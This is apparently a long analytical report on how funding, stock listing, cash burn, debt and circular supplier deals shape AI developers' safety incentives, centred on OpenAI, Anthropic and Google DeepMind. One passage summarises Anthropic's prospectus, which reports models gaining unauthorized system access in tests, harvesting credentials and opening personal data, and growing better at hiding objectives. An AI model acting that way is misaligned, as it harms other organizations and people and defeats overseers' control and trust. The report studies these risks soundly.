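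The effect of money on risk also depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more resources for each firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but can make development safer if the number of firms is below a certain cutoff. Above the cutoff, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, and extra resources add to the danger. Abundant money could push an industry past the cutoff by keeping more firms in the race.

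### Expansion with spare cash

An older line of research, begun by Michael Jensen, suggests that managers with spare money will use it to expand their companies. His 1986 paper, *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money, but managers tend to keep it because running a larger company gives them more power and usually higher pay.

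Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies together had yearly cash flows of $48.5 billion. They needed to shrink because people were using less oil. Instead they kept exploring, although by some estimates each dollar spent on exploration produced only 60 to 90 cents of value, or less. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, for example, and Exxon bought the office equipment maker Vydec.

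Jensen thought the argument mattered less for fast-growing companies that have highly profitable projects but no free cash flow, because they have to keep returning to investors, who examine their plans each time. This describes OpenAI better than Alphabet. Jensen's remedy, taking on debt so that managers must pay out the cash, would not help safety either. To shareholders, precautions that only protect strangers are as wasteful as drilling an unprofitable oil well, and debt would push managers to cut both.

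Companies with no spare cash can still overexpand if they expect somebody to rescue them. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, where the government covered losses through subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers who expected these rescues had little reason to watch their costs and wanted almost unlimited new investment.

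Private investors can act like Kornai's governments. Suppose a backer has put $100 million into Birch, which needs another $50 million to finish a product that will earn $80 million. The backer would not have started had it known the total would be $150 million, but the first $100 million is already spent, so it does better by paying the rest. If Birch can foresee this, it has less reason to be frugal. It may also be less afraid of accidents if it thinks its backer would pay for those too. A developer's budget could be too soft in a boom for this reason, then too hard in the bust that follows because of financing risk.

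Jensen and Kornai give reasons to doubt that a developer with money to spare would expand its safety team without being pushed. Neither shows that it would neglect safety, since the safety team could grow along with the rest of the company.

### Who would be left without the money

Defenders of outside funding reply that the race would go on without it. Without a backer, a careful Alder would close and leave the market to Birch. Companies rich enough to fund themselves would stay. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and it could hardly have competed without investors. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson said Anthropic wanted to show "it’s possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", so that rivals would compete on safety as well.

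Some people who share Anthropic's worries think it has made matters worse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On that view, investors paid for one more fast competitor. But a market of rich companies would not necessarily be more dangerous. It would have fewer firms, and in Shavell's model, firms with more to lose take more care.

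The reply is stronger on the cause of the pressure. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can make firms release AI too early even when, acting together, they would choose the best timing for society. Removing the investors would not remove the rivalry. Comparing developers funded by a parent company's profits, such as Google DeepMind, with those that depend on investors would help separate the effect of rivalry from that of investors. If both groups test equally briefly before release, the prize they are competing for probably matters more than who funds them.

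It would also help to know whether rivals slow down when a careful developer does. In Gan's model they do, but not by as much, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies. If real rivals respond even less, a careful developer has to justify its funding by its own conduct or by safety methods that others adopt.

A long shortage of money would be the most informative test. If the least careful developers closed first, that would mean cheap money had been keeping them in business, as the critics believe. If the careful ones closed first, or gave up their precautions to survive, that would support the defenders of patient funding.

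## The case that stock markets can be as patient as private investors

Critics of Anthropic's listing expect public shareholders to be less patient than the company's earlier private investors. Some economists and legal scholars doubt that public shareholders in general are less patient. They accept that many people hold a share for only a few months, but they don't think this forces companies to plan only a few months ahead.

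### Forty years of warnings

Since the 1970s, critics have accused American companies of short-termism, which means giving up greater long-run value for better results soon. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan argued that if companies had neglected useful investments for decades, their profits should have suffered by then. Instead, profits were high, and so were share prices relative to profits, which suggests that investors expected further growth. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites Kaplan on share prices and adds that companies' spending on research and development (R&D) grew from $31 billion in 1980 to $297 billion in 2013. After adjusting for consumer prices, which nearly tripled, the increase was a little over threefold.

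The argument from profits is the weakest part of this case. Even the Adam Smith Institute's *Short termism n*, which doubts that companies are short-sighted, found it unconvincing. A company that stops investing reports higher profits for a while, and one with few competitors can earn well for much longer without investing much.

In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2020), the law professor Mark Roe looked for damage from short-termism in economy-wide data. Shares had been changing hands faster for decades, and activist investors, who buy shares to press managers for changes, had become far more common. If these pressures make companies short-sighted, the damage should have grown along with them.

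| What short-termism should cause | What Roe found |
|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment falls faster in the United States than in countries that rely less on stock markets | It fell about half as fast as in other rich countries |
| Companies drain their cash by buying back their own shares | Net payments to shareholders were $3.3 trillion from 2007 to 2016, but extra long-term borrowing brought in $3.75 trillion |
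| R&D declines | R&D grew as a share of the economy from the late 1970s to 2016 |
| Investors avoid companies whose profits are far off | The five most valuable companies, all technology firms, sold for 35 times their yearly earnings |

Roe blames the fall in American investment mainly on the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. Factories were using only 75% of their capacity in January 2017, compared with 81% before the crisis, so their owners had little reason to buy more equipment.

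The borrowing figure is less reassuring for safety spending than for investment, because a company that borrows to buy back shares has the same cash as before but has replaced equity, which it never had to repay, with debt that is due on fixed dates.

Roe does not claim that every listed company plans well, and admits that such broad figures could hide some damage. He argues in part that when a listed company drops a promising line of research, a start-up with venture funding can take it up. This is reassuring about the economy's total supply of research, but safety work does not transfer in the same way, because Birch's tests do not make Alder's model safer if Alder skips its own. A race between companies to build better models would also raise R&D. Comparisons of individual listed and private firms bear more directly on what a single developer would do, though Roe considers them contradictory.

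### Impatient owners of a patient company

A company never has to repay the money it gets by selling shares. This is usually true of private rounds too, but a venture fund has its own deadline and will eventually press for a sale or a listing. On an exchange, a shareholder who wants to leave sells to somebody else, and the company keeps its cash. Shareholders also could not push the company into bankruptcy over missed payments, as a lender could.

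These shareholders don't need to be patient. Suppose Alder will earn nothing for ten years and $100 million in every year after that, and investors want a return of 8% a year. Alder is worth about $579 million today. A year from now its profits will be a year closer, and it will be worth about $625 million. Somebody who buys the shares now and sells them in a year makes 8%, even though Alder has earned nothing, and the next owner can do the same.

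If safety tests delayed all of those profits by two months, Alder's value would fall by only about 1.3%. But if Alder also lost a tenth of the future profits because customers left during the delay, its value would fall by more than a tenth. Shareholders also have to be able to judge profits ten years away. When they can't, they look at this year's figures, and managers are again in the situation Stein described.

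Stock market investors have been willing to buy companies that lose money. Roe notes that some biotechnology companies list before they have a drug to sell. SpaceX had a market value of $2.5 trillion in June 2026 despite losing $5 billion the year before, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Does AI Pose a Risk in Retirement Portfolios*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows. But these investors were paying for growth, and a high share price gives a manager more to lose by slowing down.

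Investors can also accept a safety cost in advance by paying less for the shares. Before Anthropic filed, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to weigh a public benefit might lead some investors to do this. If investors value Alder at 20 times its profit and expect it to keep spending $15 million a year on safety, they will pay $300 million less for the company. The founders and early investors bear that loss. Anyone who buys at the lower price can earn an ordinary return while the safety work continues. They would still gain if Alder abandoned the work, but they could hardly complain that Alder had misled them about its cost.

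A low share price can still hurt a company by making its staff poorer and new funding more expensive. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of their wealth depended on later prices.

The cost of raising money matters less to a company that won't need to raise any soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before the share sale and noted that it had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. That would get it through a long slump in its share price. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing. If its sales disappoint, it may need investors again.

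### What Anthropic had to tell its shareholders

A private developer can keep bad news among a few investors. A company that offers shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the important risks, and investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out something important. After listing, the company must keep publishing reports and faces penalties for misleading shareholders. A manager who hides a safety failure therefore risks a lawsuit as well as the damage from the failure.

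Anthropic's prospectus shows how much this can reveal. Mills reported that its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models' abilities might improve faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

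*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes further warnings from the company. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic said that if the models misbehaved in that work, they could weaken its systems or the training of later models, or end up operating "outside of our intended controls". The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are safe. A catastrophe might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover.

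The warning about insurance is useful to investors but gives them little reason for caution. This is an instance of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, because damage too large to insure is probably also too large for Anthropic to pay, which limits how much investors can lose.

Anthropic also told investors that it had lost the American government as a customer on principle. It had refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose it chose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute might make other customers delay or cancel purchases. Investors had access to all of this information and still bought $81.3 billion of its shares. Public investors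 will therefore fund a company that turns down some business, although nobody knows how much more they would have paid if Anthropic had accepted the government's terms.

Investors may not be prepared for larger sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and reads it as a sign that the company will not slow the development of leading models unless the whole industry does. If that reading is right, the share price probably allows for some lost contracts but not for a long pause, so a long pause would shock investors.

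These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The law can punish a company for hiding a dangerous test result from its investors, but not for disclosing the result and releasing the model anyway. A thorough warning also protects the company, because a shareholder who read it would struggle to claim they were misled. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic had said little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus covering them. Disclosure would probably change more at a secretive developer than at Anthropic, which had discussed such dangers publicly for years.

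### Owners of the whole market

A shareholder who owns shares across the whole market has a selfish reason to care when one company harms others. The legal scholar Madison Condon used this incentive in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) to explain why large investment firms press oil companies to pollute less. Such an investor gains from a precaution whenever its share of the cost is smaller than its share of the damage avoided.

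Condon imagines the asset manager BlackRock forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. If this lowered both share prices by 20%, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies. Using a standard climate model, Condon estimates that BlackRock would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of its portfolio, leaving it $3.4 billion better off. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification, partly because it leaves out how other oil producers would respond.

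The same reasoning can change the decision about releasing an unsafe model. In the earlier example, releasing it immediately was worth 99 to the company's owners and waiting was worth 95, while the release imposed an expected harm of 100 on other people. A fund that owned the same fraction of every listed company would want to wait if more than 4% of that harm fell on the other listed companies. It would lose less by waiting if the customers who left went to a rival it also owned.

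Listing puts more of a developer in the hands of such investors. Index funds, which buy a slice of every company on a set list, add newly public companies once they qualify. *AI Giants May Soon Enter Your Retirement Portfolio. Should You Worry?* (Baron, 2026) pointed out that many Americans could therefore own part of an AI developer without choosing to. But harm affects these funds only if it lowers the value of something they own. They would lose money from a cyberattack that closes factories, but very little from fraud against people with no savings.

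Large investors sometimes act on such reasoning. Condon reports that by 2019, 360 institutions with $34 trillion between them supported a campaign for lower emissions. In 2020, a majority of Chevron's voting shareholders backed a resolution urging the company to align its lobbying with the Paris climate agreement, according to a Jotwell review of Condon's article. Investors could press an AI developer in the same way, but they would have to estimate the damage without anything as established as a climate model.

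The developer might not have to listen, however. Dharmapala and Khanna (2023), in *Controlling Externalities*, argue that index funds have little influence over companies with a controlling shareholder, which many large technology companies have. At Anthropic, the founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters. Across the 25 technology-focused firms around the world that Dharmapala and Khanna studied, controlling shareholders had from about 50% to nearly 100% of their wealth in the company they controlled. The share was over 90% at both Amazon and Facebook. Founders with extra votes could sell most of their shares, spread the money across the market and still keep control. This would give them a financial reason to care about harm to other companies, but few have done it.

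In 2022 a shareholder sued Meta's directors, alleging that they ignored the harm the company's decisions did to its shareholders' other investments. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024. It held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, whatever else those shareholders own.

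## Cash burn, runway and dependence on very large funding rounds

How much protection investors give to safety spending depends on how soon developers will need more money from them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers that relied on outside money to grow, both had large financial demands in late 2026, but OpenAI's need was more immediate. It was burning tens of billions of dollars a year and struggling to raise more. Anthropic roughly covered its costs and had just completed the largest share sale in history, but it had promised its suppliers over three times as much money as investors had ever given it.

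### What OpenAI burns

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, $3 billion more than its own target. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, and nearly $6 billion to sales and marketing.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. The earlier forecast was $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The two-year total has hardly changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but OpenAI now expects to burn much more of it in 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* reported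 that the company burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters to reach $45 billion.

The longer forecasts have changed even more. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an expected burn of $115 billion through 2029 and said OpenAI's strategy needed "near-constant fundraising". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared two later forecasts for 2026 to 2030. In May 2026 OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of about $305 billion, and in July it expected $278 billion. In company accounts, free cash flow means the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, so a negative figure is cash burn. Jensen used the term more narrowly. If the $278 billion still holds, OpenAI will burn about $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or $64 billion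 a year, although it expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030.

OpenAI's expected spending on computing rose even as its expected cash burn fell. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July its figure was $856 billion, though this may include some infrastructure that the earlier figure left out. Both changes are possible because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) found that OpenAI had no debt in June and spent just $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment.

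OpenAI's plans depend on revenue growing very quickly, and in the autumn it stopped doing so. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, a rate of only $40 billion a year. Some of the difference is probably real growth during the quarter, but OpenAI's annualized figure also includes a forecast, because the company adds the money from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

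### How long OpenAI's cash would last

OpenAI is private and does not publish its accounts. The latest cash balance from company documents, reported by PYMNTS, is $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, up from $40 billion three months earlier. In December an unnamed source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, without saying how much of it was cash.

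These two figures give very different runways. If OpenAI burns the $41 billion it expected to burn between April and December, the lower figure falls to about $32 billion at the end of 2026.

| Cash at the end of 2026 | Burn from 2027 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $130bn | $40bn every year | Spring 2030 |
| $130bn | $40bn in 2027, then $64bn a year | Spring 2029 |
| $32bn | $40bn every year | Autumn 2027 |

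The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because it leaves out any money OpenAI has received since March. In February the company announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The round later grew to $122 billion. OpenAI's cash rose by only $33 billion in the first quarter, and it burned $3.7 billion, so at most $37 billion of the round had arrived by the end of March. If the other $85 billion has arrived since, along with the $11 billion that Deutscher reported in November, OpenAI would end the year with about $128 billion. The anonymous source's figure is therefore believable if the investors have paid in full.

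Investors don't always pay at once. SoftBank agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI in 2025, but approved the last $22.5 billion only that October, The Information reported. After announcing a huge round, a developer may still have to satisfy its backers for months before it has all the money.

OpenAI probably has more than two years of runway, which is comfortable for a start-up. But it would have to raise money well before that runs out, and its forecast for 2026 was wrong by $20 billion.

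### Anthropic's profit, loss and much larger loss

Anthropic has used far less of its investors' money than OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and had $131 billion left, so it had used only about $10 billion since 2021, less than OpenAI burns in an average quarter of 2026. Anthropic had a cash surplus of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

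Whether Anthropic's third quarter was profitable depends on which costs one counts. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which is a profit of about $2.5 billion. This measure excludes two non-cash costs. The first is the shares Anthropic gave employees as part of their pay, worth about $1.1 billion judging by the other figures, which would reduce the profit to $1.4 billion. The second is a $2.0 billion charge for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Subtracting both gives the official result, an operating loss of $567 million.

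Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it dilutes the other owners, as a funding round would. The adjusted figure, which excludes this pay, is more useful for calculating runway because the company still has the money. But it overstates the company's ability to fund itself from customer revenue alone, because employees would ask for cash if they stopped wanting the shares.

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Investors had decided Anthropic was worth more, which made its shares more valuable and increased what it owed on the notes. Accountants record that increase as a loss. The same effect caused most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year.

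OpenAI's accounts can be misleading in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* put its net loss for the first quarter of 2026 at $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion came from revaluing investors' rights. The operating loss was $9.3 billion, including $2.3 billion of pay in shares. OpenAI's cash was falling at less than a fifth of the rate of its net loss, so dividing its $73 billion by the net loss would have wrongly suggested that it would run out of money within a year.

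### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares for at most $64 billion, based on the price range of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Strong demand let it offer more shares at a higher price, and the banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. The final offering was $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Seven companies that supply chips or computing, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement. This brought the total Anthropic raised to $117.6 billion before fees. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the company was worth $1.5 trillion at that price.

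The table lists the two companies' main funding rounds. The figures for 2025 and for Anthropic in February 2026 are the ones the companies announced at the time.

| Developer | Date | Amount | Valuation, including the new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn |
| OpenAI | Announced February 2026, later enlarged | $122bn | $852bn |
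| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn |
| Anthropic (IPO and private placement) | November 2026 | $117.6bn | $1.5tn |
| OpenAI | Still open in December 2026 | $20bn sought | $1.25tn |

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already lowered both the amount and the valuation in its unfinished round and has given investors more time to decide. The $11 billion from early November was apparently part of this round, as the valuation is the same. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI's listing, now postponed to 2027, might have to value the company at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved soon.

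Investors seem to have doubted OpenAI in particular, since they gave Anthropic a record sum in the same month, and in a weak stock market. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses combined. Its trouble therefore doesn't look much like the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described, in which investors stay away only because they expect others to. A general loss of confidence in AI would be a harder test, and neither company has faced one at its present size.

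### A developer inside a profitable company

Google DeepMind has no funding rounds, valuation or runway of its own. Its parent, Alphabet, can fund it from advertising profits. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. A disappointing model could embarrass Google DeepMind, but it would not make it hard for Alphabet to pay its bills.

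Google announced plans this year to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, Axios reported. Data centers have become so expensive that even a very profitable company looks for outside money. Investors in Alphabet judge the whole company, so they have less reason to care whether one model comes out two months late.

Relying on a rich parent company has its own drawbacks. Alphabet's profits protect Google DeepMind from running out of money, but its safety spending depends on how much a few Alphabet executives value it, whereas OpenAI can look for another investor if one loses interest. Those executives could cut the safety budget at short notice even with plenty of cash available, and they may also want models quickly to defend the search business.

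### Why years of cash may not be enough

Anthropic's runway looks very long. Nolan reported that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and the share sales brought this to about $264 billion. But Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in the amended prospectus, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is well above the estimates that readers had drawn from the first version. Rijo noted that one of these commitments, to Google's cloud business, grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions.

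The payments stretch over about two decades. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total is due before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion is under deals that allow cancellation or depend on conditions not yet met.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for the first twelve months. If revenue never grew beyond that, Anthropic would have taken in about $290 billion and owed about $440 billion by the end of 2030. Its $264 billion would cover the gap and leave $110 billion, or about $26 billion a year, for staff and all other expenses. Anthropic could probably survive four years without growth, but it would then have little money left and more than $450 billion of commitments still to pay. Williams concluded that Anthropic's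 annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

Developers commit to buying computing years ahead because waiting is also expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than computing it had booked years ahead. A developer that books too little has to pay these higher prices or turn customers away.

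Booking too much computing is more dangerous than booking too little. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if a company bought enough computing for revenue of $1 trillion and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He said a forecast of rapid growth that was off by a single year could ruin the company.

Suppose a developer expects revenue of *R* next year and commits to costs of *cR*. If revenue turns out to be *fR*, it gains or loses (*f* − *c*) × *R*. For example, suppose a developer earns $50 billion now, expects $150 billion next year and commits to spending 80% of that, or $120 billion. It makes $30 billion if the growth comes on time, but loses $70 billion if the growth comes a year late, which is more than half of what OpenAI reportedly has. It loses money if revenue falls more than 20% short of expectations, and OpenAI was about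 that far behind its own in November.

A safety delay can cause this kind of shortfall. OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, which it would reach if annualized revenue rose steadily from $50 billion to $160 billion during the year. Delaying that growth by two months would reduce its 2027 revenue by about $17 billion. A company without commitments could cut its costs during the delay, but OpenAI mostly could not, because it would have already booked most of its computing. Its cash burn would therefore rise from $40 billion to something like $57 billion. OpenAI did withhold a model in the autumn of 2026, but a single late model would not stop all growth, so this estimate is high.

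Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically faster AI progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety requirements, possibly in the same year that the $69.8 billion falls due.

High valuations add to the need for growth. The research firm PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Investors have since paid prices that value the company about 50% higher.

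A fall in OpenAI's share price could also increase its cash burn. At its first-quarter pace, the company pays staff over $9 billion a year in shares. If employees expected the price to fall and insisted on cash instead, yearly burn would rise from $40 billion to $49 billion, and the runway would shrink from three and a quarter years to a little over two and a half. OpenAI could also keep paying in shares by issuing more of them, which would dilute its other owners.

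Suppliers watch the developers' prospects as well, because they build data centers years before the developers pay for them. On December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 12%, and Nvidia's fell by 8%. Forlini noted, however, that Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. A nervous supplier can ask for payment in advance or build less, and either would hurt even a developer that still had years of cash.

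## Debt, supplier financing and circular deals behind AI computing

The companies that supply OpenAI's computing borrow heavily to provide it. If funding becomes scarce, their lenders could affect OpenAI as much as its own shareholders do. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

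### Why a loan is a weaker buffer than shares

Suppose Alder, the careful developer from the earlier examples, needs $100 million for computers. It can sell shares, or it can borrow at 10% interest and repay the loan in five equal yearly payments of $26.4 million. If safety tests then delay its next model and sales are poor for a year, shareholders would have to wait for their profits, but Alder would still have to pay a lender $26.4 million that year.

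Debt can also make a company's owners more reckless. In the earlier example of an unsafe model, the company was worth 100 after a harmless release and 95 after waiting, so the owners released the model if the chance of disaster was below 5%. If the company owes lenders 60, the owners keep 40 after a harmless release and 35 after waiting, so they release the model if the chance of disaster is below 12.5%. The lenders would bear most of the loss in a disaster and get none of the gain from releasing early.

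The lenders would rather wait, because at a 1% chance of disaster they can expect 59.4 if the company releases the model and the full 60 if it waits. This gives them a stronger reason than a venture fund has to insist on safety tests, but only while the borrower can wait and still make its payments. If the borrower is about to run out of cash, the lender wants the sales now.

### How a circular deal works

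In a circular deal, invested money returns to the investor as purchases. Suppose a chipmaker called Flint wants to sell more chips, and a data-center company called Granite wants a reliable tenant.

1. Flint pays $100 million for new shares in Alder.
2. Alder agrees to rent computing from Granite for five years at $100 million a year, and to pay whether or not it uses the machines. Such contracts are called take-or-pay.
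3. Granite shows the contract to lenders, who lend it $240 million. It adds $60 million of its own and buys $300 million of chips from Flint.
4. Flint records a $300 million sale immediately.

If the chips cost Flint $90 million to make, it has spent $190 million, received $300 million, and still owns part of Alder. Most of the money for the chips came from the lenders, who would not have lent to Granite without Alder's promise to pay rent. Flint's investment helped make that promise believable.

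The sale is real, since Granite has paid for the chips and owns them. Whether there is real demand for the computing depends on where the $500 million of rent comes from. Flint's money covers a fifth of it. If revenue from people who use Alder's models covers the rest, Flint has only helped a sound business start sooner, much as a carmaker's loan helps a buyer with a salary get a car sooner. If Alder covers the rest by selling more shares, demand for the chips depends on investors' hopes, and Flint's sales will fall when those investors stop buying.

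The deal also does less for safety than it seems to. Alder has raised $100 million but promised $500 million in rent, so it could hardly use the money to pay for longer testing.

The actual deals have similar proportions. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 circular transactions since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). The equity would cover about 21% of those commitments. The debt could temporarily cover almost half, but borrowers must repay it, so customers or new investors must eventually supply most of the money.

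Outsiders have trouble telling which of the two it will be. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The developers' accounts can help, because they separate revenue from money raised, but OpenAI does not publish any.

### The main arrangements

Headline figures for these deals often include money that nobody has paid or even firmly promised.

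| Arrangement | Headline sum | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI | Up to $100bn (September 2025) | A $30bn stake, agreed in early 2026 |
| Nvidia supports OpenAI's Ohio data center | $250bn guarantee and $350bn of chip financing | Talks, as of July 2026 |
| AMD gives OpenAI the right to buy its shares | Up to 160 million shares (October 2025) | No shares at signing; the right takes effect in stages |
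| Oracle provides computing to OpenAI | About $300bn over five years | Bond sales by Oracle of $18bn in September 2025 and $25bn in February 2026 |
| CoreWeave provides computing to OpenAI | $22.4bn of contracts | Nearly $19bn of debt at CoreWeave by September 2025, for all its customers |
| Meta and Blue Owl build a data center in Louisiana | $27bn | About $27bn of bonds, which their joint company owes |

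Nvidia's support for OpenAI has taken three forms in less than a year. It began with a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. By February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was calling the sum "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). The planned investment became a $30 billion purchase of shares, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported. In July, Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026) described talks for Nvidia to guarantee debt for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, with a further $350 billion of financing for chips.

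Nvidia pays nothing at first for a guarantee, but it must pay if OpenAI cannot. OpenAI needs the guarantee because it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, as Dina reported. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate on $250 billion by two percentage points, the borrowers would save $5 billion a year. This large subsidy applies only to computing that uses Nvidia's chips.

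OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, works in the opposite direction, because the supplier gives its customer shares. OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips in return for warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The first warrants take effect when OpenAI installs the first gigawatt, and the last only if AMD's share price also reaches $600. At that price all the shares would be worth $96 billion, so the warrants amount to a discount on the chips that grows if the deal makes AMD more valuable.

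Both the warrants and Nvidia's original plan tied the reward to installing chips, so a developer that slowed its expansion to study a safety problem would have received the money later or not at all.

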